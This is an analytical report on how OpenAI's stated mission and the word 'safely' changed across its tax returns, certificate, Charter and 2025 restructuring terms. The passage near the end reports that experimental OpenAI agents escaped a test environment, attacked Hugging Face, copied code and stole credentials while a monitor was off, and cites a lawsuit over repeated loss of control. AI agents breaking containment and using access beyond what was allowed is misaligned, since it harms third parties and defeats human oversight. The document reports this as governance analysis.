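But the grants are very weak evidence of why OpenAI deleted "safely." OpenAI had paid all of them by the end of 2024, and it could have chosen the new mission sentence as late as November 2025. For most of 2024, the latest return the public could read was the one for 2022, which included the word. The grants also paid for research by outsiders, so they don't show how carefully OpenAI trained and released its own models. OpenAI chose the grant labels, and the return does not describe the projects behind them.

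The nonprofit's later grants make it even harder to connect the word with the spending. Bloomberg Government reported that in 2025 the nonprofit awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, for purposes such as AI literacy, technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. Its total for the year was about $41 million. If both figures cover the same grants, at most about $1 million was left for everything else, including safety, whose share fell from 82% to a few percent at most.

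After that drop, OpenAI announced more safety funding without restoring the word, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the deletion mattered. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year, according to Fortune, or about 130 times what it gave in 2024. OpenAI's plans included independent testing of AI models, stronger industry standards and basic research on preventing safety problems. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba was to lead this work.

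The earlier returns don't show a link between the mission's wording and safety spending either. OpenAI described neither of its 2022 grants as safety work, though that was the first year its mission statement contained "safely." The nonprofit's safety spending seems to have depended on which grant program it was running at the time.

### The return for 2025

With the usual extension, the return for 2025 was due on November 16, 2026. The New York Times obtained the return and published a story about it on December 1. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces part of that story. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

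Slashdot's extract and IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, focus on the money. Neither quotes the mission line, so they don't show whether OpenAI kept the 2024 wording.

The 2024 return probably did use that sentence, give or take a word. The OpenAI Foundation still had it on its website in the fall of 2026, without the "that" after "ensure." IT之家 also cites an earlier comment by a Foundation spokesperson, who described the mission as ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. The comment refers to AI, not AGI, but it is a paraphrase in another language, so the difference may mean nothing. Neither version mentions safety or financial return. Anyone who wants the exact wording can ask the Foundation for a copy of the return.

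## The purpose clause and the Charter over the same years

The mission statement on OpenAI's 2024 return had been in its Charter since April 2018. In April 2020, OpenAI made it the nonprofit's legal purpose by amending the certificate of incorporation. For more than five years after that, the certificate and the returns gave different missions. The certificate also included the word "safely" about three and a half years before a mission statement on a return did, but only in a sentence about what OpenAI "may" do.

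### The 2015 certificate

Delaware received OpenAI's original certificate on December 8, 2015, three days before the public launch. Article Third, on the organization's purpose, opens with the standard language limiting a charity to exempt purposes, which the IRS looks for in its organizational test. It then gives OpenAI's own "specific purpose" as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of technology related to AI.

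In the rest of the clause, OpenAI states that the technology "will benefit the public," that it will seek to open-source the technology when applicable, and that the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person." OpenAI does not mention safety, AGI or humanity in the clause, so it went beyond its stated legal purpose when it wrote on its first return that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology."

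The word "funding" suggests a foundation that pays other people to do research, but OpenAI was running its own laboratory. The mismatch was probably not a legal problem, because the clause ends by letting the corporation do anything lawful that furthers its purposes, and hiring researchers clearly does.

The ban on private gain allows a charity to pay market salaries and own a profitable company, but not to give its income or assets to insiders. Article Fifth states this restriction explicitly and adds that OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in the certificate. If OpenAI closed, its remaining assets would go to another charity or to a government for public use.

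In The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, Ebrahim describes the original purpose as making OpenAI's findings "public and royalty-free." This description is closer to what OpenAI told the IRS in 2016 than to the certificate.

### The Charter of April 2018

OpenAI introduced the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, and said it had refined them over two years with comments from people inside and outside the organization. The Charter defines the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity." OpenAI wrote in the next sentence that it would try to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI."

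The mission sentence does not mention safety. This mattered little in the Charter, where a section on safety followed, but OpenAI put the sentence on line 1 of its 2024 return without that section.

In the section on long-term safety, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to pushing other developers to adopt it. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for precautions, so it also committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

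Even if a rival reached that point, OpenAI would have to decide whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI defined neither term, so a board that didn't want to stop could probably justify continuing.

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it was publishing most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It gave no commercial reason for publishing less. The certificate still contained the sentence about open source, but the words "when applicable" in that sentence allowed OpenAI to follow both documents.

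### The Charter's legal standing

OpenAI's Charter is a policy statement on its website. The title is confusing because "charter" in corporate law often means a certificate of incorporation. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the Charter as a document from a private-sector company. Presumably OpenAI's board could revise it without approval from a court or a state official.

OpenAI gave the Charter more force by writing it into contracts. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) reproduces a notice from the top of OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees. The notice gives the nonprofit's mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity." Under the notice, the duty to this mission and to the Charter's principles takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Nearly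 the same notice opens OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed another company in the group.

These notices help explain what OpenAI meant when it told the IRS that its companies were "legally bound" to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The contracts' wording of that mission included the word "safe."

The notices do more to protect OpenAI from its investors than to protect the public from the company. Suppose OpenAI delayed a model for six months of testing and lost customers. An investor who sued over the lost profit would have signed a document accepting that risk. Someone who thought the testing was too short would have a hard time enforcing the contract, because they hadn't signed it.

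The Charter also contains the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and OpenAI could not create one to humanity just by declaring it. Aprill and colleagues explain that the directors owe their duties to the nonprofit itself, in light of its charitable purposes. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." A member of the public who thought the directors had betrayed the purpose would normally have to persuade an attorney general to act.

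### The 2020 amendment

OpenAI rewrote its purpose clause in amended articles that *Not for Private Gain* dates to April 23, 2020. In 2025, Rose Chan Loui, who heads a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, quoted most of the new clause as OpenAI's current legal purpose.

| Subject | December 2015 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
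| Research | OpenAI funds it | OpenAI may conduct it, fund it or both |
| Public benefit | the technology "will benefit the public" | the same |
| Openness | "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |
| Private gain | "not organized for the private gain of any person" | private gain still excluded |
| Safety | not mentioned | "may also" support efforts "to safely develop and distribute such technology" |

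The main purpose became more ambitious and more specific. Under the 2015 clause, OpenAI could have met its purpose by funding useful work on speech recognition. The 2020 clause makes OpenAI responsible for how AGI turns out, with research as one of the means.

OpenAI dropped open sharing from its mission statement in November 2019, and five months later it took "open source" out of the certificate. Under the new wording, it only has to seek to "distribute" its technology, which could mean selling access to it. Seven weeks after the amendment, OpenAI launched its first product, the API for GPT-3, and the timing suggests that it made the change with the API in mind. But the old wording would probably have allowed the API anyway, since it included "seek to" and "when applicable".

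"Safely" is better placed in the certificate than in the later returns. In the certificate it describes how people develop and distribute the technology, which directly covers the training and experiments that the 2022 mission statement covered only indirectly. However, the word appears in a sentence beginning "the corporation may also," so OpenAI "will" seek to distribute the technology but only "may" support efforts to develop it safely.

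A lawyer might add such a sentence to make clear that certain spending falls within the charity's purpose. The sentence also covers studies of AI's effects on society and "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives." In the same year, OpenAI gave $10 million to UBI Charitable, whose initials stand for universal basic income. That grant would have been a poor fit for the 2015 clause, which focused on funding AI technology, but it fits the 2020 clause much better. OpenAI may have drafted the sentence with such grants in mind.

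OpenAI's directors could probably make the change on their own. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in California in 2017, the corporation's members vote on amendments to the certificate, and its only members are the directors. (OpenAI may have revised those bylaws by 2020. They capped the board at seven, and the return for 2020 counts eight.)

### Two missions at once

The table shows where safety appeared in each text, up to the restructuring of October 2025.

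| Period | Mission statement on the latest return | Purpose clause | Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 to April 2018 | "safe AI technology" | no mention | not yet published |
| April 2018 to April 2020 | "safe AI technology" | no mention | "safe and beneficial AGI" |
| April 2020 to late 2023 | "safe AI technology" | may support efforts to "safely develop" AGI | same |
| Late 2023 to October 2025 | "safe AI technology" and "safely" | same | same |

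OpenAI completed at least four returns after the amendment, for 2020 through 2023, with a mission statement that did not match its legal purpose. It very likely completed the 2019 return after the amendment too. The clearest example is the 2020 return, which Chris Clark signed almost 19 months after OpenAI adopted the new clause. On line 1, OpenAI still gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence."

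This did not necessarily make the return false, because work on digital intelligence can help ensure that AGI goes well. But a reader of line 1 would not have learned that OpenAI's legal purpose now concerned AGI. Despite its omissions, the 2024 return was the first whose mission statement matched the main purpose in the 2020 certificate.

OpenAI should have reported the amendment to the IRS on Part VI, line 4. An organization that answers "Yes" there has to describe the change on Schedule O. Schedule O of OpenAI's 2020 return has no entry for line 4, so OpenAI either answered "No" or left out the description.

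The explanation may be innocent. The form's question covers changes made since the organization filed its previous return. OpenAI filed its 2018 return in November 2019, so on that reading the amendment belonged on the 2019 return. The IRS's instructions limit the line to changes made before the end of the tax year, which would put it on the 2020 return. But OpenAI has not always followed that limit. On its 2024 return, it reported a name change from October 2025.

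The amendment got so little attention that specialists missed it. In January 2024, almost four years later, Aprill and colleagues gave the 2015 wording as OpenAI's legal purpose, citing a copy of the certificate that OpenAI had filed with California's charity registry in 2017. They interpreted this wording using the returns for 2016 and 2021, and concluded that the mission was to build AGI that benefits humanity. Neither return's mission statement mentions AGI. The 2016 statement uses the phrase "digital intelligence", which they quote in a footnote.

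### Whether safety is part of the legal purpose

Some directors had reportedly wanted to balance expansion with AI safety before they dismissed Altman in 2023. Aprill and colleagues wrote that, even under the 2015 wording, this issue "goes directly to the charitable purposes." They did not explain why, but their argument was probably that technology that harms people does not "benefit the public." The 2020 clause would have given them a stronger case, because it requires OpenAI to "ensure" a good outcome and mentions safe development.

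When opponents of the restructuring restated the purpose, they usually included safety in it. The letter *Not for Private Gain* describes the charitable purpose as "safely developing AGI for the benefit of humanity." In Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, Michael Dorff and Tyler Whitmer, who both signed that letter, give the mission as ensuring that AGI "is built safely and benefits all of humanity." The quoting is more careful in the summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Whitmer, *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, which describes the purpose as ensuring AGI is safe and "benefits all of humanity," with safety outside the quotation marks.

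These paraphrases are a problem for the open letter, which asks the attorneys general to hold OpenAI to the "plain text" of its articles. The main purpose in that text does not include "safely," and the sentence that does include it is optional. Dorff and Whitmer seem to have recognized that the existing wording was weak. They wanted OpenAI to spell out in the new company's certificate what it means to ensure that AGI is safe.

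Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, read the clause much as the opponents did. According to the announcement on Delaware News, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology." Most of the quoted words come from the optional sentence, but replacing "may also" with "including through" makes safe development part of the mission rather than an extra. A court would not have to accept this reading, but it matters a good deal because Jennings's office is one of the two that can enforce the purpose.

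In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the whole enterprise would remain committed to "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity." They cited the Charter for the mission, not the certificate. That letter would make it hard for OpenAI to tell Bonta's office that safety was outside its purpose.

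If a dispute did reach a court, the returns might matter. *Not for Private Gain* explains that courts in both states read a nonprofit's articles much as they read a contract. Delaware courts apply the plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts are more willing to consider outside evidence, provided the text could reasonably have the meaning that the evidence supports. A lawyer arguing that "benefits all of humanity" includes safety could then produce the 2022 and 2023 returns, in which OpenAI told the IRS its mission was AI that "safely benefits humanity." Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony would also help because it described the nonprofit's mission as "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial."

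### Building AGI or making sure it goes well

There was so much agreement about safety that the dispute in 2025 was mostly about whether OpenAI's purpose was to build AGI. *Not for Private Gain* argues that it was not, and that the purpose in OpenAI's articles must take precedence over its wish to build AGI. It quotes Greg Brockman as saying in 2019, "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity."

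In one letter, OpenAI's lawyers wrote both that the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and that it was "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity."

The choice of verb affected what OpenAI could justify. The restructuring plan of December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Chan Loui considered that a change of purpose, because controlling how OpenAI develops AGI was the nonprofit's main work. A charity generally needs a court's approval to use assets it already holds for a new purpose. Under a doctrine called cy pres, it must show that the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and then use the assets for a purpose reasonably close to the original.

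OpenAI's best argument would have been that its purpose was impracticable, since investors would not fund AGI development while a charity was in control. The argument works if the purpose is to build AGI, but if it is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, OpenAI could pursue it more slowly and with less money, or help another developer. Chan Loui rejected the argument for this reason, saying in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* that OpenAI seemed to be "conflating" the two purposes.

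The text supports Chan Loui's position. The main verb in the 2020 clause is "to ensure", and research comes after "including by", so research is a means. In the Charter, OpenAI also counted helping others to build AGI as success. The Charter gives OpenAI's side some support too, because it says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, which OpenAI's lawyers quoted to Bonta. But that is a claim about how to achieve the mission, and OpenAI could abandon it without changing its purpose.

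A specific purpose also limits what a charity can sell. *Not for Private Gain* asks readers to imagine a nonprofit responsible for safe nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spent the money on other good causes. The letter cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. The 2020 amendment strengthened this argument because the new clause is more specific than the old one. Public Citizen pointed Bonta to a harsher remedy in a California law that lets the attorney general seek to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes.

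OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would keep control after all, so no change of purpose was under way. Its lawyers also wrote that the nonprofit "has always been organized" for the purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. As a description of what the founders wanted, this is defensible. As a statement about the certificate, it is wrong for the years before April 2020, when the purpose was to fund AI technology and the clause did not mention AGI. (Delaware's announcement contains the same mistake, attaching the 2020 wording to the incorporation in 2015.)

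This raises the question of which purposes govern the money OpenAI received before the amendment. OpenAI began 2020 with $30.8 million in net assets, in addition to its stake in the capped-profit company. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, says that a charity's board must follow its bylaws and state law to change the charity's purposes, and that these typically require notice to regulators. It adds that Delaware courts treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's purposes. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) similarly says that in California, a charity's assets belong exclusively to its charitable purposes.

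The older assets might still be subject to the 2015 clause, including its sentence about open source, if the 2020 amendment changed OpenAI's purpose, but not if it only restated that purpose more precisely. A court seems more likely to accept that the amendment was a restatement, because ensuring that AGI benefits humanity fits fairly well within funding AI for the public benefit. Replacing "open source" with "distribute" is harder to describe as a restatement, but the old sentence required so little that a donor would struggle to show what the change took away.

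## The October 2025 restructuring terms on mission and safety

When Altman signed the tax return with the one-sentence mission on November 17, 2025, OpenAI had been under an agreement with California's attorney general for three weeks. The agreement covers safety in far more detail than any of OpenAI's tax returns. It refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so dropping "safely" from the return did not affect the agreement.

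### The new structure

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI converted its capped-profit company into OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must normally balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the newly renamed OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors 47%.

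The Foundation's 26% stake wouldn't usually be enough to choose a company's board, but the Foundation also holds Class N common stock, a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint directors and also lets it remove them. This control doesn't depend on the size of its stake, which has probably shrunk. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition behind the open letter of the same name, calculated that a share sale in March 2026 would have cut the stake to about 22.3% if all the shares sold were new.

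Shareholders other than the Foundation also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a clause in the company's certificate that lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote, they would have needed about 90% of their own votes at closing to remove a director without the Foundation's support, and the Foundation would then have chosen the replacement.

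### The company's mission

California Attorney General Rob Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for largely the same commitments. The California office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, contains Bonta's terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes the statement of no objection that Jennings issued the next day.

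Both sets of terms require the company to have the same mission as the nonprofit. California's terms identify it as the mission "as currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate. Since 2020, that mission has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company's own certificate, filed on October 28, lists the same mission as its public benefit. The mission statement on the 2024 return therefore matches the main legal purpose of both organizations.

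The company can't change its mission without the Foundation's written approval. The nonprofit's mission has less explicit protection, because OpenAI promised California only that it would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization." If the board later changed the mission in the nonprofit's certificate, it would no longer match the company's, which would arguably break the agreement. But the memorandum doesn't separately forbid such a change, so Bonta might have to use ordinary charity law to stop it.

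The terms also cover OpenAI's Charter. In California's version, the company "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's summary is firmer and lists the use of those principles as part of the commitment. Not For Private Gain welcomed the Charter's inclusion, but noted that its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate, and OpenAI had not put it there.

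### Safety decisions and shareholders

In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that the directors of a public benefit corporation would not have to put OpenAI's mission first unless its certificate changed their default duties. OpenAI later promised that the new company's governing documents would require the mission to guide safety decisions.

The final rule is stricter than that promise. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or any other interest. OpenAI put the rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, using a section of Delaware law that lets a certificate depart from the usual rules on how a board runs a company.

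Suppose testers find that a new model helps people write malware, and fixing it would take three months and cost $2 billion in lost sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger. OpenAI's directors can't consider the loss to shareholders, but they can consider the good the model might do during those three months. One of them might also argue that the sales would advance the mission by paying for safety research or keeping OpenAI ahead of a careless rival, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the director was sincere.

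Under the company's certificate, directors must decide safety issues by reference to a mission whose main sentence does not mention safety. The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues," except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides.

On matters other than safety and security, the directors can weigh the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain expressed regret about this and gave lobbying as an example of where the two might conflict. Under the capped-profit structure, the mission came first in every decision. OpenAI still described that rule on its 2024 return, but by the time Altman signed the return, the company running the business had to put the mission first only on safety and security.

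### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in 2024, remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It reviews safety practices in "model development and deployment." It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings as an observer. Kolter must also receive any safety information that the directors receive.

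OpenAI also agreed that the company and the nonprofit would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. It is hard to judge how much this adds. The memorandum bases the committee's authority on a board resolution of September 15, 2024, and the approval right on "current practice." According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract as of September 2026. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public is not.

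### Notice to the attorneys general

The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the mission in the company's certificate, a weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware's summary refers more generally to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance."

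Notice gives Attorney General Bonta's office three weeks to examine the plan, with experts paid by the nonprofit, and go to court if necessary, but it does not give the office a veto. The office also gets regular meetings with the leaders of both organizations, and the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

None of these terms apply to the mission statement on Form 990. OpenAI could cut 50 words from it in November 2025 without telling either attorney general, because neither certificate changed.

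### Who can enforce the terms

Bonta's office can take a dispute over the memorandum to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. It sets no fines, so a judge would have to choose the remedy, most likely an order to comply. On OpenAI's side, only the nonprofit Foundation is a party, so if the company broke a term, the obvious first step would be for Bonta's office to demand that the Foundation use its power over the company's board.

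Bonta also agreed not to object only if the information OpenAI had provided was accurate and complete. If it was not, the attorney general could reopen the matter, but a court would find it much harder to undo a finished restructuring with thousands of shareholders than to block one in advance.

The table compares these powers with what each group could have done about "safely" while it was on OpenAI's returns.

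| Who | "Safely" on the 2022 and 2023 returns | The October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | could act on a knowingly false return, but not on a change of wording | not a party |
| California's attorney general | could cite the word as evidence of the charity's purpose | can sue over a breach of the memorandum |
| Delaware's attorney general | could cite it in the same way | can sue nonprofit directors who neglect their duties, including their oversight of the company |
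| The nonprofit's board | could drop the word on the next return | can replace the company's directors, refuse a change to its mission and, through the committee, halt a release |
| The company's shareholders | no role | can vote to remove directors, and have some rights to sue under Delaware law |
| Members of the public | could complain to an attorney general | the same |

The terms are much easier to enforce than the word "safely" was, but enforcement falls almost entirely to public officials and OpenAI's own directors. Someone harmed by an unsafe model would probably have no right to sue under the memorandum, though they could still sue over the harm itself, as before.

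### The case that the terms are weak

At closing, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. The nonprofit's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, so nearly all of the nonprofit's directors were overseeing themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

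OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. This aim is reasonable for most decisions, but it doesn't address safety decisions, in which the directors must ignore commercial success if it conflicts with the mission. The attorneys general dealt with the problem partly by requiring directors on both boards to take annual training on their duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside counsel provide.

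Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics more evidence at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety," while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely, but the restructuring terms make the nonprofit partly responsible for ensuring safety.

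Critics also worry about financial interests. Besides its shares, the Foundation holds a warrant that will give it many more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition Not For Private Gain argued that this could make the nonprofit favor speed when caution would serve the public better. The company was also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would bring in more investors. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides which ones qualify. In September 2026, the coalition counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having business ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who ran banks that were OpenAI customers.

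The attorneys general of California and Delaware thought they had secured a good deal. California's Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. Delaware's Kathy Jennings said OpenAI had agreed to governance that "requires primacy for safety and security," and warned that her state was "not shy to go into the courtroom."

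The coalition Not For Private Gain considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission, but still called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control altogether. Both views are defensible, since the terms are much stronger than what OpenAI first proposed but weaker than what it had before.

### Delays, a new director and the Hugging Face attack

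Kolter testified at the same trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said there had been no pushback. This is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real, and it weakens Weissman's argument. But the passages Not For Private Gain quotes do not identify the models or show whether the requests came before or after the restructuring.

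OpenAI also met the deadline for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, seven weeks early. (California's term refers to a "current" director, which, read strictly, could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's has no such limit.) *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the 11 directors still served on both boards. It also says that OpenAI had to staff the committee properly. The memorandum is less specific and requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company.

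The most serious test came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models broke out of a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks largely on their own. They copied private code and stole internal credentials.

OpenAI had received warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's own reports, on June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. One of OpenAI's main monitoring systems was not running on these tests.

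These were decisions about safety and security, so the mission-only rule should have applied to any that reached the board. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on who made the decisions and why. If engineers continued because they misjudged the danger, they were careless, but the directors may not have put shareholders first. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

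The committee's clearest power is to halt releases, which would not have helped because these models attacked Hugging Face before any release. Preventing the attack would have required the committee to use its broader authority over development, and for that it has to know what is happening inside the company. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. That seems fair as a reason to investigate, but the public evidence doesn't establish a breach.

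As of September 2026, the coalition knew of no amendment to the company's certificate and no event that would have required 21 days' notice. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual mission report, due around late October.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the state's investigation.

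In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which would also apply to a company with no charitable parent. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and to impose civil penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Under these laws, Bonta can seek financial remedies that the memorandum does not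 list, and he does not have to prove what the directors were thinking when they made a safety decision.

The memorandum is unlikely to protect OpenAI from the suit, because both sides agreed that it would not affect their rights in other litigation. Keeping the word "safely" in the mission statement would probably not have made much difference. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public with specific assurances, such as that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and it can compare those assurances with OpenAI's records. The state would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI's mission was not to build AI that "safely benefits humanity."

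## The February 2026 reports and the dispute over what the deletion means

OpenAI's 2024 tax filing had been public for about three months before its new mission statement got much attention. In February 2026, three writers published accounts of the change. They agreed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" and the clause about financial return. But they didn't all compare the same filings, and one made mistakes that affect what the deletion seems to mean.

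The delay is easy to understand. Charity Navigator, a site that rates charities, scores OpenAI's nonprofit 0% on disclosure of its tax form, Form 990, and the form does not flag changes to the mission.

### Three accounts of one edit

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, published *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) in The Conversation, where academics write for the general public. The Week (2026) reprinted it on February 15, and The Fletcher School at Tufts posted a copy. The original is better to read because the Fletcher copy is missing several linked phrases, including the one that identifies the new statement as coming from the 2024 return.

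Ebrahim worked from the returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Those returns were enough to show that "safely" had disappeared, but not that OpenAI had added it only in 2022. Ebrahim wrote that OpenAI "used to say" it aimed for AI that safely benefits humanity. This is correct, but a reader could easily assume the word had been there from the start.

Ebrahim concluded that the board had "apparently abandoned its mission of safety" and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had let this happen. Ebrahim's preferred alternatives mostly concerned ownership. When Health Net, a nonprofit health plan in California, became a for-profit insurer in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit health foundation, giving the foundation majority control. Another nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute, owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, a public benefit corporation like OpenAI's. Either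 arrangement might have given OpenAI's nonprofit more control over the business, but neither would have put "safely" back into its mission.

The dates weaken the criticism of the attorneys general. Ebrahim noted that it was unclear whether California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had known about the deletion. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI is dated October 27, 2025, and Altman signed the return three weeks later, so Bonta could not have seen the finished form when he made the agreement. He had access to the certificate of incorporation, which does not mention safety in the company's main purpose. If the attorneys general made a mistake, it was accepting that purpose as the company's mission without adding safety to it.

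Willison's comparison, published on February 13, is the best record of the text because it covers all nine returns. He used an AI coding tool to arrange the statements as successive versions in a git repository, which programmers use to track edits. Readers can see exactly which words OpenAI changed each time, including the addition of "safely" on the 2022 return. Willison dated the last edit to 2024, the tax year, but OpenAI could have made it as late as November 2025. He offered little interpretation beyond joking that OpenAI could "finally start focusing on that need to generate financial returns."

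Fortune published *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) on February 23. Gioino reported that the magazine had reviewed every filing, and printed all the wordings. The article relied mainly on Ebrahim to explain their significance. It also connected the deletion to lawsuits accusing OpenAI and Altman of negligence, wrongful death and assisted suicide.

### What Fortune got wrong

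Several of Gioino's claims conflict with the returns or with other records.

| Claim in Fortune | What the records show |
|---|---|
| "Safely" was in every earlier filing | It was in two of the eight earlier returns, for 2022 and 2023 |
| OpenAI changed its mission statement six times | There are six wordings, so five changes: for 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024 |
| The 2024 return was the last one claiming tax-exempt status | The nonprofit is still a 501(c)(3) charity and has filed a return for 2025 |
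| Ebrahim was the first to notice the change | Ebrahim wrote that "highly specialized outlets" had reported it |
| The nonprofit gave up 74% of its control | It owns about a quarter of the company but appoints its whole board |

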